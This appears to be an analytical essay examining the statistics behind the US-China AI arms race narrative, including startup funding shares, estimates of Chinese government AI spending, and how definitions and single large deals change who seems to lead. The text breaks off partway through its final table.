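# Headline statistics and the narrative of an AI arms race

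## What the arms race claim says and what numbers are asked to prove

The AI arms race narrative is the claim that states, above all the United States and China, are in a contest for supremacy in artificial intelligence (AI) that one will win and the other lose. It took hold in Washington in 2017. The politicians, generals and company executives who repeat it often cite a headline statistic, a single figure quoted without its method or uncertainty, to show who is ahead. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2019, pointed to China's data and research budget as evidence that America was losing. *Artificial Intelligence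 Isn’t an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) opens with his remark and replies to it. Others have cited shares of startup funding, counts of papers, patents and researchers, or the gap between the two countries' best models.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who speak of an AI arms race may mean that two states are competing, that one is overtaking the other, or that the competition justifies faster development. Someone can accept the first claim but doubt the second, or accept both and still want slower development with more testing.

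The claim that two states are competing is about their intentions and reactions. Evidence for it would be plans and budgets on one side that change because of what the other side does. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, supplied some of this evidence in July 2017, when it called AI "a new focus of international competition" in a national plan (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). An arms race is narrower. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre used a test from Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that an arms race involves abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rival states at once. Wallace took 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, as the historical norm and more than 10 percent as the mark of a race. Scharre found no such race in AI, since Bloomberg Government had put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in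 fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

That conclusion is probably right for 2020, but the figure is poor evidence for it, because Wallace's criterion is a rate of growth and 0.7 percent is a level. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's request for AI money later rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is about 31 percent a year. That growth would meet Wallace's criterion if it covered AI alone, but the criterion covers military spending as a whole, of which $1.8 billion is a very small share. The two sources' figures for Pentagon AI spending in neighbouring years also differ by a factor of about six, presumably because their compilers counted different things.

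Some critics doubt that more than one side is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Transformer emphasizes that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work). The omission is good evidence against a state-led Chinese sprint to AGI, but weak evidence against competition in general, since the State Council wrote in 2017 of building a "first-mover advantage".

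Showing that one country is overtaking the other requires a series of measurements of the same quantity, made in the same way for both countries on at least two dates, with an error smaller than the gap. It also requires an explanation of why that quantity matters. A single share, however large, cannot show that either country is gaining, and neither can two shares if the compiler changed the method between them. A revision is a change to the published figure for a given period because of new data or a new method, rather than because of events. A reader who sees only the newest number cannot tell which kind of change produced it.

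The claim that the contest justifies haste requires the most evidence. It holds only if a lead lasts once somebody has it, speed produces that lead, and the losses from rushing are smaller than the gains. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, collect recent examples of officials treating all this as settled. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), this frame has dominated debates about AI regulation since 2022. The argument is older, since Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

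Arbel and Tokson argue against haste because AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have held for decades, and that AI able to improve itself might turn a short lead into a long one, though they doubt the growth would be exponential. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superhuman AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the system. A statistic about who is ahead doesn't settle these questions, and a senator can propose the same bill to protect an American lead or to close a deficit.

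### From the 2017 plan to the language of 2026

China's State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. The plan aimed to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry of more than 1 trillion yuan (the source of the $150 billion figure that Americans came to quote). The prominent statistic of this period was the share of startup funding. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) uses a count in which China's share rose from 11 percent of the world total in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, against 38 percent for the United States.

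In its November 2019 interim report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, emphasised spending on research and development. It complained that federal funding had fallen to "pre-Sputnik levels", according to Nextgov's *Government Needs Investment, Cooperation on AI* (2019). In its 2021 final report, the commission favoured composite indexes as evidence, which combine many measures into one ranking. The commissioners wrote in NSCAI's *Chapter 9* that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead but that the gap was "closing quickly".

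Computing power became the main focus in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and officials grew more worried about who would reach AGI first. In November 2024, another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

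DeepSeek released R1 on the day in January 2025 that Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Since then the prominent figure has been the gap between the two countries' best models. Analysts often express it as a lag, the number of months between the leading country's model reaching some level of capability and the follower's model reaching it. The goal of the race has also changed. Under Biden it was AGI, but for David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, which neither a lag in months nor a share of startup funding measures.

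### Inputs, outputs and capability

Money, people and computing power are inputs to AI development. Papers and patents are outputs of research. Capability is what finished models can do, which researchers measure by testing them. These are only loosely connected. Investors can fund ten companies to build the same product, and a university can reward its staff for the number of papers they publish, whether or not anyone uses the results.

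China's record shows that high counts of papers and patents can coexist with weaknesses in AI. In the 2017 plan, the State Council noted with satisfaction that the country ranked second in the world in scientific papers and invention patents, but a paragraph later it regretted the lack of "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. By the early 2020s, China had become the largest producer of AI research publications. According to Singer and Sheehan, the arrival of ChatGPT then showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. China's lead in publications was real, but it had not indicated the deficit in language models.

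Inputs can mislead in the opposite direction. Zhipu AI, one of China's better-known developers, has raised around $2 billion over its lifetime, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Anyone judging by money would have expected a Chinese reasoning model to take far longer than four months to follow o1. (DeepSeek is a different company from Zhipu, so this is a rough comparison, but the difference in scale between the two countries' laboratories is not in doubt.)

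Which country leads can depend on which input is measured. *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the United States has a stronger workforce of highly skilled researchers, but predicts that neither it nor China will gain a durable advantage from algorithms, because so much of the field is open. In 2019 Eric Schmidt, who chaired the national security commission, also distinguished between inventing AI, where he thought the West led, and adopting it at scale, where he thought China might sometimes be faster. He put China ahead in facial recognition surveillance and financial technology, according to FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’*.

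Earlier arms races were easier to measure. An analyst could count battleships in 1910 or missiles in 1965, although the count didn't show how well anyone would use them. There are so many statistics about AI that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants", as James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, puts it. Lewis then concludes that America leads, based on his own selection of statistics, in which the United States has twice as many private-sector researchers and almost three times the investment.

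### How a national share moves when nothing has happened

Many headline statistics are national shares: one country's part of a world total. The arithmetic is a single division. If a statistician finds $x_A$ in country A, $x_B$ in country B and $x_R$ in the rest of the world, the share of country B is

$$s_B = \frac{x_B}{x_A + x_B + x_R}$$

The difficult part is getting the three numbers. The statistician must make several decisions, each of which can change the share: what counts as AI, which source to search, which country to assign each item to, how to treat a few very large items, and which dates the year covers.

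In an invented example, a statistician finds $100 million of investment in AI startups in one year: $50 million in country A, $40 million in country B and $10 million elsewhere. Each later row of the table changes just one decision from the first row.

| Decision | A | B | Rest | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting count | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40% |
| Definition: a maker of robot vacuum cleaners in B, worth 10, is no longer "AI" | 50 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
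| Coverage: a second database has 20 more in B, from announcements in the local language | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50% |
| Assignment: a firm worth 10, with its head office in A and its engineers in B, now belongs to B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 50% |
| Large items: the statistician sets aside one deal of 20 in B as untypical | 50 | 20 | 10 | 25% |
| Timing: a deal of 10 in B, signed in December and paid in January, moves to the next year | 50 | 30 | 10 | 33% |

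Investors behave the same way in every row, yet B's share ranges from a quarter to a half, and B is ahead of A in two of the rows. Assigning a firm to one side or the other has an especially large effect relative to the firm's size. Reassigning a firm worth 10 from A to B changes the gap between them by 20, because A loses what B gains. The world total stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the change. The decisions can also be combined. Using the wider database and reassigning the firm gives B 70 out of 120, or 58 percent.

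Large items differ a little from the rest because the big deal did happen, but it is a mistake to read it as a trend. Japan's share of the combined performance of the world's supercomputers rose from under 8 percent in 2019 to over 24 percent in 2020. Japan's computing industry had not tripled in a year; most of the rise came from one very good computer, Fugaku.

### An early warning about the rhetoric

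*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of the race narrative. The two Cambridge researchers finished the paper in November 2017, four months after the State Council released its plan. They accepted that the narrative reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's ambitions and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers. But they warned that it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would leave room for collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at the conference on AI, ethics and society where they presented it.

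Their distinction implies that a wrong statistic can do the same damage as a right one, because a government that believes it is behind can drop a safety test whether or not it is behind. Hagendorff (2019) soon took up this point in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, arguing that the harm follows whether the race is real or only a story. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further and called the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, the real danger to each country.

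The argument for this mechanism is stronger than the evidence for it. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash in which 19 people died. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that haste can cut testing short but not whether race talk causes haste. More direct evidence comes from a single conversation. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the White House released its Action Plan, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a Chinese participant say that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

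## Shares of startup funding

Early in 2018, CB Insights, a New York company that sells data on startups and their investors, reported that China's share of the world's AI startup funding rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, against 38 percent for the United States. The company measured equity funding, the money that investors pay for a stake in a company. MIT Technology Review commented "So long, America" in *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year* (2018), and journalists and politicians continued to quote the 48 percent for years.

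Articles that repeated the CB Insights statistic sometimes changed its meaning. The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) described the 38 percent that went to American startups as money "funded by the US". CB Insights had sorted the money by the startups' location, not the investors', and some of China's share came from American investors. *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* (Peng, 2018) reports that CB Insights counted 20 deals in 2017 in which American investors backed Chinese startups, twice as many as in 2016.

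Reports of the world total also differ. MIT Technology Review and Ouyang (2018), in *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms*, gave it as $15.2 billion, but Peng, writing about the same CB Insights report, gave $12.5 billion. None of them explains the difference. It may be a simple error, but more likely CB Insights revised its data. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) recorded CB Insights' earlier total for 2016 as $5 billion. The 2018 report put growth in 2017 at 141 percent, and $15.2 billion divided by 2.41 is $6.3 billion, so CB Insights must have raised its 2016 figure by about a quarter. The same growth from $5.2 billion, which would round to the old total, gives $12.5 billion, so Peng's number seems to come from older data. Peng gives the same shares, 48 and 38 percent, so the ranking doesn't change.

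### A lead that depended on ByteDance

Chinese startups received 48 percent of the money from only 9 percent of the deals. American startups signed 50 percent of the deals, down from 77 percent in 2013. The average Chinese deal was about seven times as large as the average American one, based on each country's share of the money divided by its share of the deals.

ABI Research, a technology market research firm, made its own count and found the same pattern. In ABI Research's *Chinese AI Startups Overtake American Peers for Venture Capital Investments* (2018), Chinese startups raised $4.9 billion from 19 deals in 2017, and American startups raised $4.4 billion from 155. In millions of dollars, the averages are

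$$\frac{4900}{19} \approx 258 \quad \text{(China)}, \qquad \frac{4400}{155} \approx 28 \quad \text{(United States)}.$$

China led by $0.5 billion, about the value of two average Chinese deals. Excluding a single Chinese deal larger than $0.5 billion would put the United States first.

The largest Chinese recipient in ABI's count was ByteDance, the maker of the news app Toutiao and the video app Douyin, which had raised more than $3 billion. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* dates a $3 billion investment in Toutiao to 2017 and calls it the largest of the year. Excluding that money, Chinese startups raised $1.9 billion, less than half the American total.

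It isn't obvious whether ByteDance was an AI company in 2017. Its algorithms chose what each user saw, and the OECD's economists described its Toutiao app as an AI-powered recommendation system. Rapp and O'Keefe reported in *These 100 Companies Are Leading the Way in A.I* (2018) that ByteDance had raised $3.1 billion, more than any other company on CB Insights' list of the 100 most promising AI startups. But its investors were buying a fast-growing media business. Facebook and YouTube also used machine learning to rank content, but Facebook and YouTube's owner were already publicly traded, so no count of startup funding could include them. Counting recommendation apps as AI therefore adds billions of dollars to China's total and very little to America's. That imbalance seems a better reason to distrust the 2017 ranking than any dispute over the definition of AI.

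The same problem probably affects the CB Insights figure. At a world total of $15.2 billion, China's share comes to about $7.3 billion and the United States' to about $5.8 billion, a gap of $1.5 billion. If CB Insights included ByteDance's $3 billion, as its list of AI startups suggests, removing it would leave China with 35 percent and the United States with 47 percent.

### Other counts of 2017

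The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published an unusually full account of its method. Its economists started with 2,436 companies founded after 2000 that Crunchbase, a commercial database of startups, had classed as AI. They added 689 more whose descriptions contained terms such as "deep learning" or "virtual assistant". About a quarter of the deals had no published value, so the economists used the average of deals under $10 million in the same country and period. These estimates made up only about 6 percent of the total value. The economists put China's share at 36 percent of roughly $16 billion, 12 percentage points below the CB Insights figure. They also warned that startups might increasingly be calling themselves AI companies because investors liked the label.

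Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing found a far larger share, 70 percent, with Chinese companies receiving $27.7 billion out of $39.5 billion in 2017, according to China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* (2018). Axios (2018) reported this to American readers as two-thirds of global AI investment. Xinhua's *AI sector sees big investment, financing in 2017* (2018) gave a similar estimate of about $28 billion for China alone.

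Most of the difference between the estimates comes from China. Tsinghua's total is about one and a half times CB Insights' outside China and nearly four times inside it. Tsinghua's researchers recorded 369 Chinese deals, while ABI recorded 19. The Tsinghua researchers presumably had better access to deals announced only in Chinese, and may also have used a looser definition of AI.

| Compiler | World total, 2017 | China's share | China's share without $3 billion for ByteDance |
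|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | $16 billion | 36% | 21% |
| ABI Research | $10.7 billion | 46% | 25% |
| CB Insights | $15.2 billion | 48% | 35% |
| Tsinghua University | $39.5 billion | 70% | 68% |

The last column is calculated from the published totals and assumes that each compiler counted the whole $3 billion. Including ByteDance changes the three smaller counts by 13 to 21 points but hardly changes Tsinghua's, in which China leads either way. The case for a Chinese lead in 2017 is therefore stronger than the fragility of the CB Insights figure suggests, provided that Tsinghua's researchers defined AI the same way in both countries. However, not all Chinese sources put China ahead. According to the World Economic Forum's *China or America*, the startup database IT Juzi and Tencent News found that American AI companies received 1.54 times as much investment as Chinese ones. Their data came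 from June 2017 and probably covered several years of investment.

The compilers do agree that Chinese funding had grown very fast. In the OECD's data, China's share was just 3 percent in 2015.

### The order reverses

The United States regained the lead in ABI's next annual count. American startups raised $9.7 billion in 2018, or 52.3 percent of the world total, according to ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check* (2019). Chinese startups raised $7.4 billion, or about 40 percent. Their funding grew by roughly half in a year, but their share fell by six points because American funding more than doubled.

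Like the Chinese lead, the American recovery in 2018 may have depended on a single deal. ABI's analysts credited the recovery partly to Cruise Automation, a self-driving car company that General Motors owned. The OECD recorded a $3.35 billion investment in Cruise by the Japanese group SoftBank in the first half of 2018, which is more than the $2.3 billion by which the United States led. If ABI counted that investment in full, the United States would not have led without it. As with ByteDance's classification as an AI company, it is debatable whether a General Motors subsidiary should count as a startup.

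In October 2019 ABI expected the American share to reach 70 percent that year, on $14 billion of investment. CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* has the best count of the full year, with American companies at $25.2 billion, or 64 percent of the disclosed world total. CSET included mergers and acquisitions, which ABI's count of venture capital left out, and found that including these deals considerably reduces China's share. The 64 percent figure therefore confirms the direction of ABI's forecast, but it can't show whether 70 percent was right by ABI's definition.

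CSET's researchers also concluded that Chinese AI investment roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017, then fell almost to its starting level over 2018 and 2019. Their Brookings article, *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, traced many of the media claims that China was overtaking America to that short boom. The decline is hard to reconcile with ABI's finding that Chinese funding grew by half in 2018. Other figures for 2018 vary too widely to resolve the discrepancy. The trade publication AVCJ counted about $5 billion across 54 disclosed Chinese deals, according to Li (2019), in *China AI*. A Chinese state research academy counted more than $31 billion in the first six months alone, as Yicai Global reported in *China Made Up 75% of World's AI Funding In 2018* (2019). Definitions may explain part of the gap, since some Chinese compilers define AI companies very broadly.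 EqualOcean, a Chinese research firm, listed Ant Financial, which runs the Alipay payment service, among the AI companies that raised the most in 2018.

### Twenty-three to one

The current headline statistic points the other way. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025. Chinese companies received $12.4 billion, so the American figure was 23 times as large. China's part of the two-country total was

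$$\frac{48}{48+38} \approx 56\% \quad \text{(CB Insights, 2017)}, \qquad \frac{12.4}{12.4+285.9} \approx 4\% \quad \text{(AI Index, 2025)}.$$

These two points can't be read as a trend because they come from different sources. CB Insights compiled the first from its own database of startup deals. Stanford took the second from Quid, a data company, and counted financing such as venture capital and private equity for AI companies that had received more than $1.5 million since 2013. Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) cautions that Quid picks out AI companies by keywords and industry tags and may misclassify some of them. It is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 56 to 4 percent comes from the change of compiler. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), CSET takes its deals from Crunchbase and also includes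 mergers and acquisitions, so switching to its data would not make the series consistent either.

The AI Index data, which come from Quid, do however show China's share falling. They put American investment from 2013 through 2025 at $757.3 billion and Chinese investment at $131.8 billion. Without 2025, China's share of the two-country total is about 20 percent. Stanford's growth rates for 2025 (160 percent for the United States and 32 percent for China) imply investment of about $110 billion and $9.4 billion in 2024, which gives China 8 percent for that year. In 2025 it had 4 percent. The ratio of American to Chinese investment nearly doubled in that year, from about 12 to 23, even though Chinese investment rose.

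OpenAI's $40 billion funding round was more than three times what all Chinese companies raised in 2025, but even without it, US companies raised about 20 times as much as Chinese companies. US companies outside California raised more than five times as much as Chinese companies. The United States also had 1,953 newly funded AI companies to China's 161, so its lead does not depend on a few very large companies, although they account for much of its size.

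The ratio compares what private investors put into companies in one year, not what was spent, and a company may take several years to spend a funding round. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) nevertheless described it as spending, saying in its headline that China had nearly closed the gap "despite spending 23 times less". DeepSeek, which relied on its founder's hedge fund when it developed R1, hardly appears in such data. Stanford HAI warns that the comparison probably understates Chinese investment because it omits guidance funds, state-backed investment funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. It also omits what large technology companies spend from their own profits, which in both countries now exceeds anything in the startup figures.

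### What the large companies spend

Capital spending, or capex, is money for long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to raise their capital spending from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026). It expects the six largest American operators of cloud data centres to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, a little under six times as much. The Chinese companies' capital spending in 2025 was five times the private investment that Stanford recorded for all of China.

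Adding the two measures together would count some dollars twice, because American AI developers use investors' money to rent computing power from cloud companies, whose capital spending pays for the data centres. Some capital spending also goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. As a rough guide, adding the AI Index figures for 2025 to Moody's forecasts for 2026 gives a ratio of about seven.

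The Chinese side of the forecast is much less certain than the American side, mainly because of ByteDance, a private company. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025) cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in 2026, half of it on AI chips. Five months later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was discussing spending up to three times that amount. Moody's cites the Bloomberg figure.

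Published accounts provide a rough check on the $140 billion forecast. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together reported capital spending of 131.9 billion yuan (roughly $20 billion) for the quarter that ended in June 2026. At that pace, they would spend about $79 billion in a year, so ByteDance and smaller companies would have to spend some $60 billion to meet the forecast. If ByteDance kept to its December plan, the Chinese total would be closer to $100 billion and the ratio closer to eight. Spending could also speed up further. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), and then 67.7 billion in the next three months.

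In 2017 ByteDance raised its money from outside investors, which gave China the lead in ABI's count and probably in CB Insights' count too. In 2026, according to Bloomberg, it plans to pay for much of its data-centre building from the roughly $50 billion in profit it made in 2025. Counts of private investment will not include that money.

A dollar also buys different things in the United States and China. Moody's notes that data-centre buildings and cooling cost much less per megawatt in China, and that local governments help with land, energy and tax. But export controls keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and the domestic alternatives are weaker. The International Energy Agency put data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 52 gigawatts in the United States and 28 in China, and expects 100 and 67 by 2030. The American lead would grow from 24 to 33 gigawatts, but the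 ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. These figures cover all data centres and do not account for chip quality.

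## Estimates of Chinese government spending

China's Ministry of Finance publishes the government's total spending on science and technology, but not how much of it goes to AI. Americans who wanted a figure for the Chinese government's AI spending often used $150 billion or $70 billion, although neither number measured government spending.

### An industry target reported as a budget

The $150 billion figure is the 2017 plan's target of 1 trillion yuan for China's core AI industry in 2030. The plan also set targets of 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) for 2020 and 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) for 2025. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, the targets refer to gross output, roughly the value of everything the industry's companies produce. Customers pay for most of that output, so the targets don't indicate how much the government will spend.

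Reuters' *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges US dominance* (2017) correctly gave the milestones as the size of core industries. The Next Web's *China says it'll be world AI leader by 2025* (2017) misreported them as government spending of $22 billion "in the next few years" and nearly $60 billion a year by 2025. The second figure is almost as large as the $63 billion that the Chinese government reported spending in 2018 on all itemised kinds of research and development. Pachal's *China thinks it can build better AI than Google* (2017) correctly explained that the government planned to create a $150 billion industry, but its headline referred to "spending tons of money" and its opening sentence said China was willing to "bet" the whole sum.

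China may have reached the 2030 target five years early. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reports that an institute under the industry ministry estimated the country's AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. That exceeds the target if the institute counted only what the State Council called the core industry. But the newspaper refers just to the AI industry, and the 2017 plan had separate, much larger targets for related industries. The estimate also measures the industry's size, and government spending could be a small or a large part of that.

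### A possible source for the $12 billion and the $70 billion

At a breakfast in Washington on July 26, 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described China's planned AI industry as "boasting [$]150 billion in cash", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. For context, she cited an Air Force estimate that spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would grow to at least $70 billion by 2020. That is growth of about 80 percent a year.

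Jamieson spoke of "total spending", which would include purchases by companies as well as the state. But *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) reported that she also told her audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending". For comparison, the article noted that the Pentagon was spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Four days after the speech, The Next Web (2018) repeated both Chinese figures beside an American total of "a couple billion".

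Commentators soon treated the $70 billion figure as a government research budget. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) cites an opinion article in The Hill that compared it with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research. Even an MIT Technology Review article that challenged the figure described it as a projection of Chinese government spending. The magazine called the figure's origin "something of a mystery" and wrote that the figure had helped spread fear in Washington that America was losing.

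Both numbers appear in earlier forecasts for the whole world. IDC (2017), a market research firm, predicted that worldwide spending on "cognitive and artificial intelligence (AI) systems" would total $12.0 billion in 2017. Jamieson gave the same amount for the same year, in nearly the same words, but for China. The $70 billion matches Bank of America Merrill Lynch's forecast for AI-based analytics in 2020, part of a predicted $153 billion market for robots and AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Where Merrill Lynch Sees AI and Robot Stocks Going From Here* (2017). Tobe's *6 predictions, 9 stocks, a, revolution, an apocalypse, and killer robots* (2015) gives the title of the bank's report as "Global Robot & AI Primer".

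Most likely, someone preparing the speech took two forecasts of the world market and presented them as figures for China. No one has confirmed this, and the Air Force did not publish its method. One number could match by chance, but it is less likely that both amounts would match in both years.

Whatever its origin, $70 billion was implausible for China alone. Two months after the speech, IDC's *Worldwide spending on cognitive and artificial intelligence systems* (2018) put the world total at $24.0 billion in 2018 and $77.6 billion in 2022. With steady growth between those years, the total for 2020 would be

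$$24.0 \times \left(\frac{77.6}{24.0}\right)^{2/4} \approx 43 \text{ billion dollars}.$$

China would have had to spend about 60 percent more than IDC expected from the entire world, including China.

### How CSET arrived at a few billion dollars

Acharya and Arnold, two researchers at CSET, made the first detailed public estimate in December 2019. They began with the Ministry of Finance's 2018 accounts, which cover central and local government. The ministry reported 64.9 billion yuan for basic research and 371.8 billion for applied research and experimental development. Acharya and Arnold then measured AI's share of two programmes that publish project descriptions, and assumed the share was the same in the rest of the budget.

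To estimate spending on basic research, Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. A keyword search of titles and abstracts found 1,268 AI grants, which accounted for 3.1 percent of the grant money. Under the foundation's own categories, AI received 1.2 percent of the money in the main programme, or 3.2 percent with automation included. Acharya and Arnold settled on a range of 1 to 3 percent.

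For applied research, they used the National Key R&D Programs, which invite bids for projects with practical goals. They reviewed 40 funding calls that listed 594 sub-projects. They counted 22 sub-projects as AI under a strict definition, which required an explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or an AI method such as neural networks, and 85 under a generous one, which also included anything described as "smart", robotic or autonomous. The calls did not give sub-project budgets, so the researchers divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. On that assumption, AI's share of the money was 3 percent by the strict definition and 13 percent by the generous one. They lowered the 13 percent to 10 percent because many of the "smart" projects probably spent most of their money on hardware.

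The defence estimate is much more speculative. The ministry's total for science and technology was 832.7 billion yuan, but its itemised lines added up to only 523.9 billion. To get an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold assumed that the missing 308.8 billion was all military, though they thought this highly unlikely. They counted 60 percent of it as research and development, based on an academic study of 2011 spending, and assumed that AI received between 1 and 10 percent of that.

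| Part of the estimate | Starting sum (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | AI spending (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defence research and development | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Total | | | 13.5–57.5 | $2.0–8.4 billion |

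The two civilian rows total $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. Acharya and Arnold asked readers not to cite the components on their own, since they had calculated them only to find the order of magnitude. They had low to moderate confidence in their main conclusion, that the government spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and very low confidence in the range of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They had moderate to high confidence that China was not spending tens of billions a year.

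The definition of an AI project in applied research has the largest effect on the total. Raising the share of applied research spending counted as AI from 3 to 10 percent adds 26 billion yuan, which is 59 percent of the gap between the lowest and highest totals. The range for basic research accounts for only 3 percent of the gap. Rounding the upper share for applied research down from 13 to 10 percent removed about $1.6 billion from the upper estimate, as much as the lower estimate for all AI spending in applied research.

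The defence ceiling depends more on whether the unitemised money was central or local spending. The 2011 study examined only central government spending, but most of the unitemised money in 2018 was local. An endnote puts the central part at 88 billion yuan and the local part at 300 billion, but at least one of these figures must be wrong, because together they exceed the total of 308.8 billion. If only the central 88 billion was military, the same method gives a ceiling of less than $0.8 billion instead of $2.7 billion.

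The conclusion that China's government was not spending tens of billions of dollars on AI research does not depend on most of these assumptions. To spend $20 billion on civilian AI research, the government would have had to devote almost a third of its itemised research budget to AI. Acharya and Arnold thought it unlikely that officials favoured AI so heavily over every other technology. They also doubted that the ministry had left out enormous sums, since the government was trying to raise research spending and had more reason to exaggerate it than to understate it. The American government planned to spend amounts similar to the CSET estimate in fiscal 2020, with nearly $1 billion for civilian AI research and about $4 billion for defence AI research.

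### The other 90 percent

Two months later, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, argued that no one could make a credible national estimate. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) put the two programmes that CSET had sampled at only about 10 percent of the $60 billion that China's central and local governments spent on non-defence research. The researchers doubted that anyone could analyse the other 90 percent in similar detail. The sample was also unrepresentative, because analysts had picked programmes they already knew funded AI.

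Colvin and colleagues made their own estimate using the definition of AI that the US government applies to its civilian research budget. Under that definition, each project belongs to a single category, and AI is separate from robotics, large-scale data analysis and eight other fields. Of 1,216 projects in the National Key R&D Programs, 61 matched a list of AI-related keywords. After reading the descriptions, they classed only 11, worth $24 million, as mainly AI. Grants from the science foundation and a dedicated AI "megaproject" brought the total to $138 million. They presented this as a lower bound for three funding programmes. Treating it as China's national AI budget would understate spending, the opposite of The Hill's mistake.

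The American definition also leaves out a good deal of American AI research. The fiscal 2020 budget listed $654 million in the AI category and another $319 million of AI work in the other categories. A fair comparison must either include robotics projects for both countries or exclude them for both.

The estimate depends heavily on the definition applied to CSET's 371.8 billion yuan of applied research. The last row is based on an early step in CSET's work, in which Acharya and Arnold set aside 303 sub-projects with any potential relation to AI, including work on sensors, telecommunications and chips.

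| What counts as AI | Share | Implied spending in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects mainly about AI, by the US budget definition | 0.7% | $0.4 billion |
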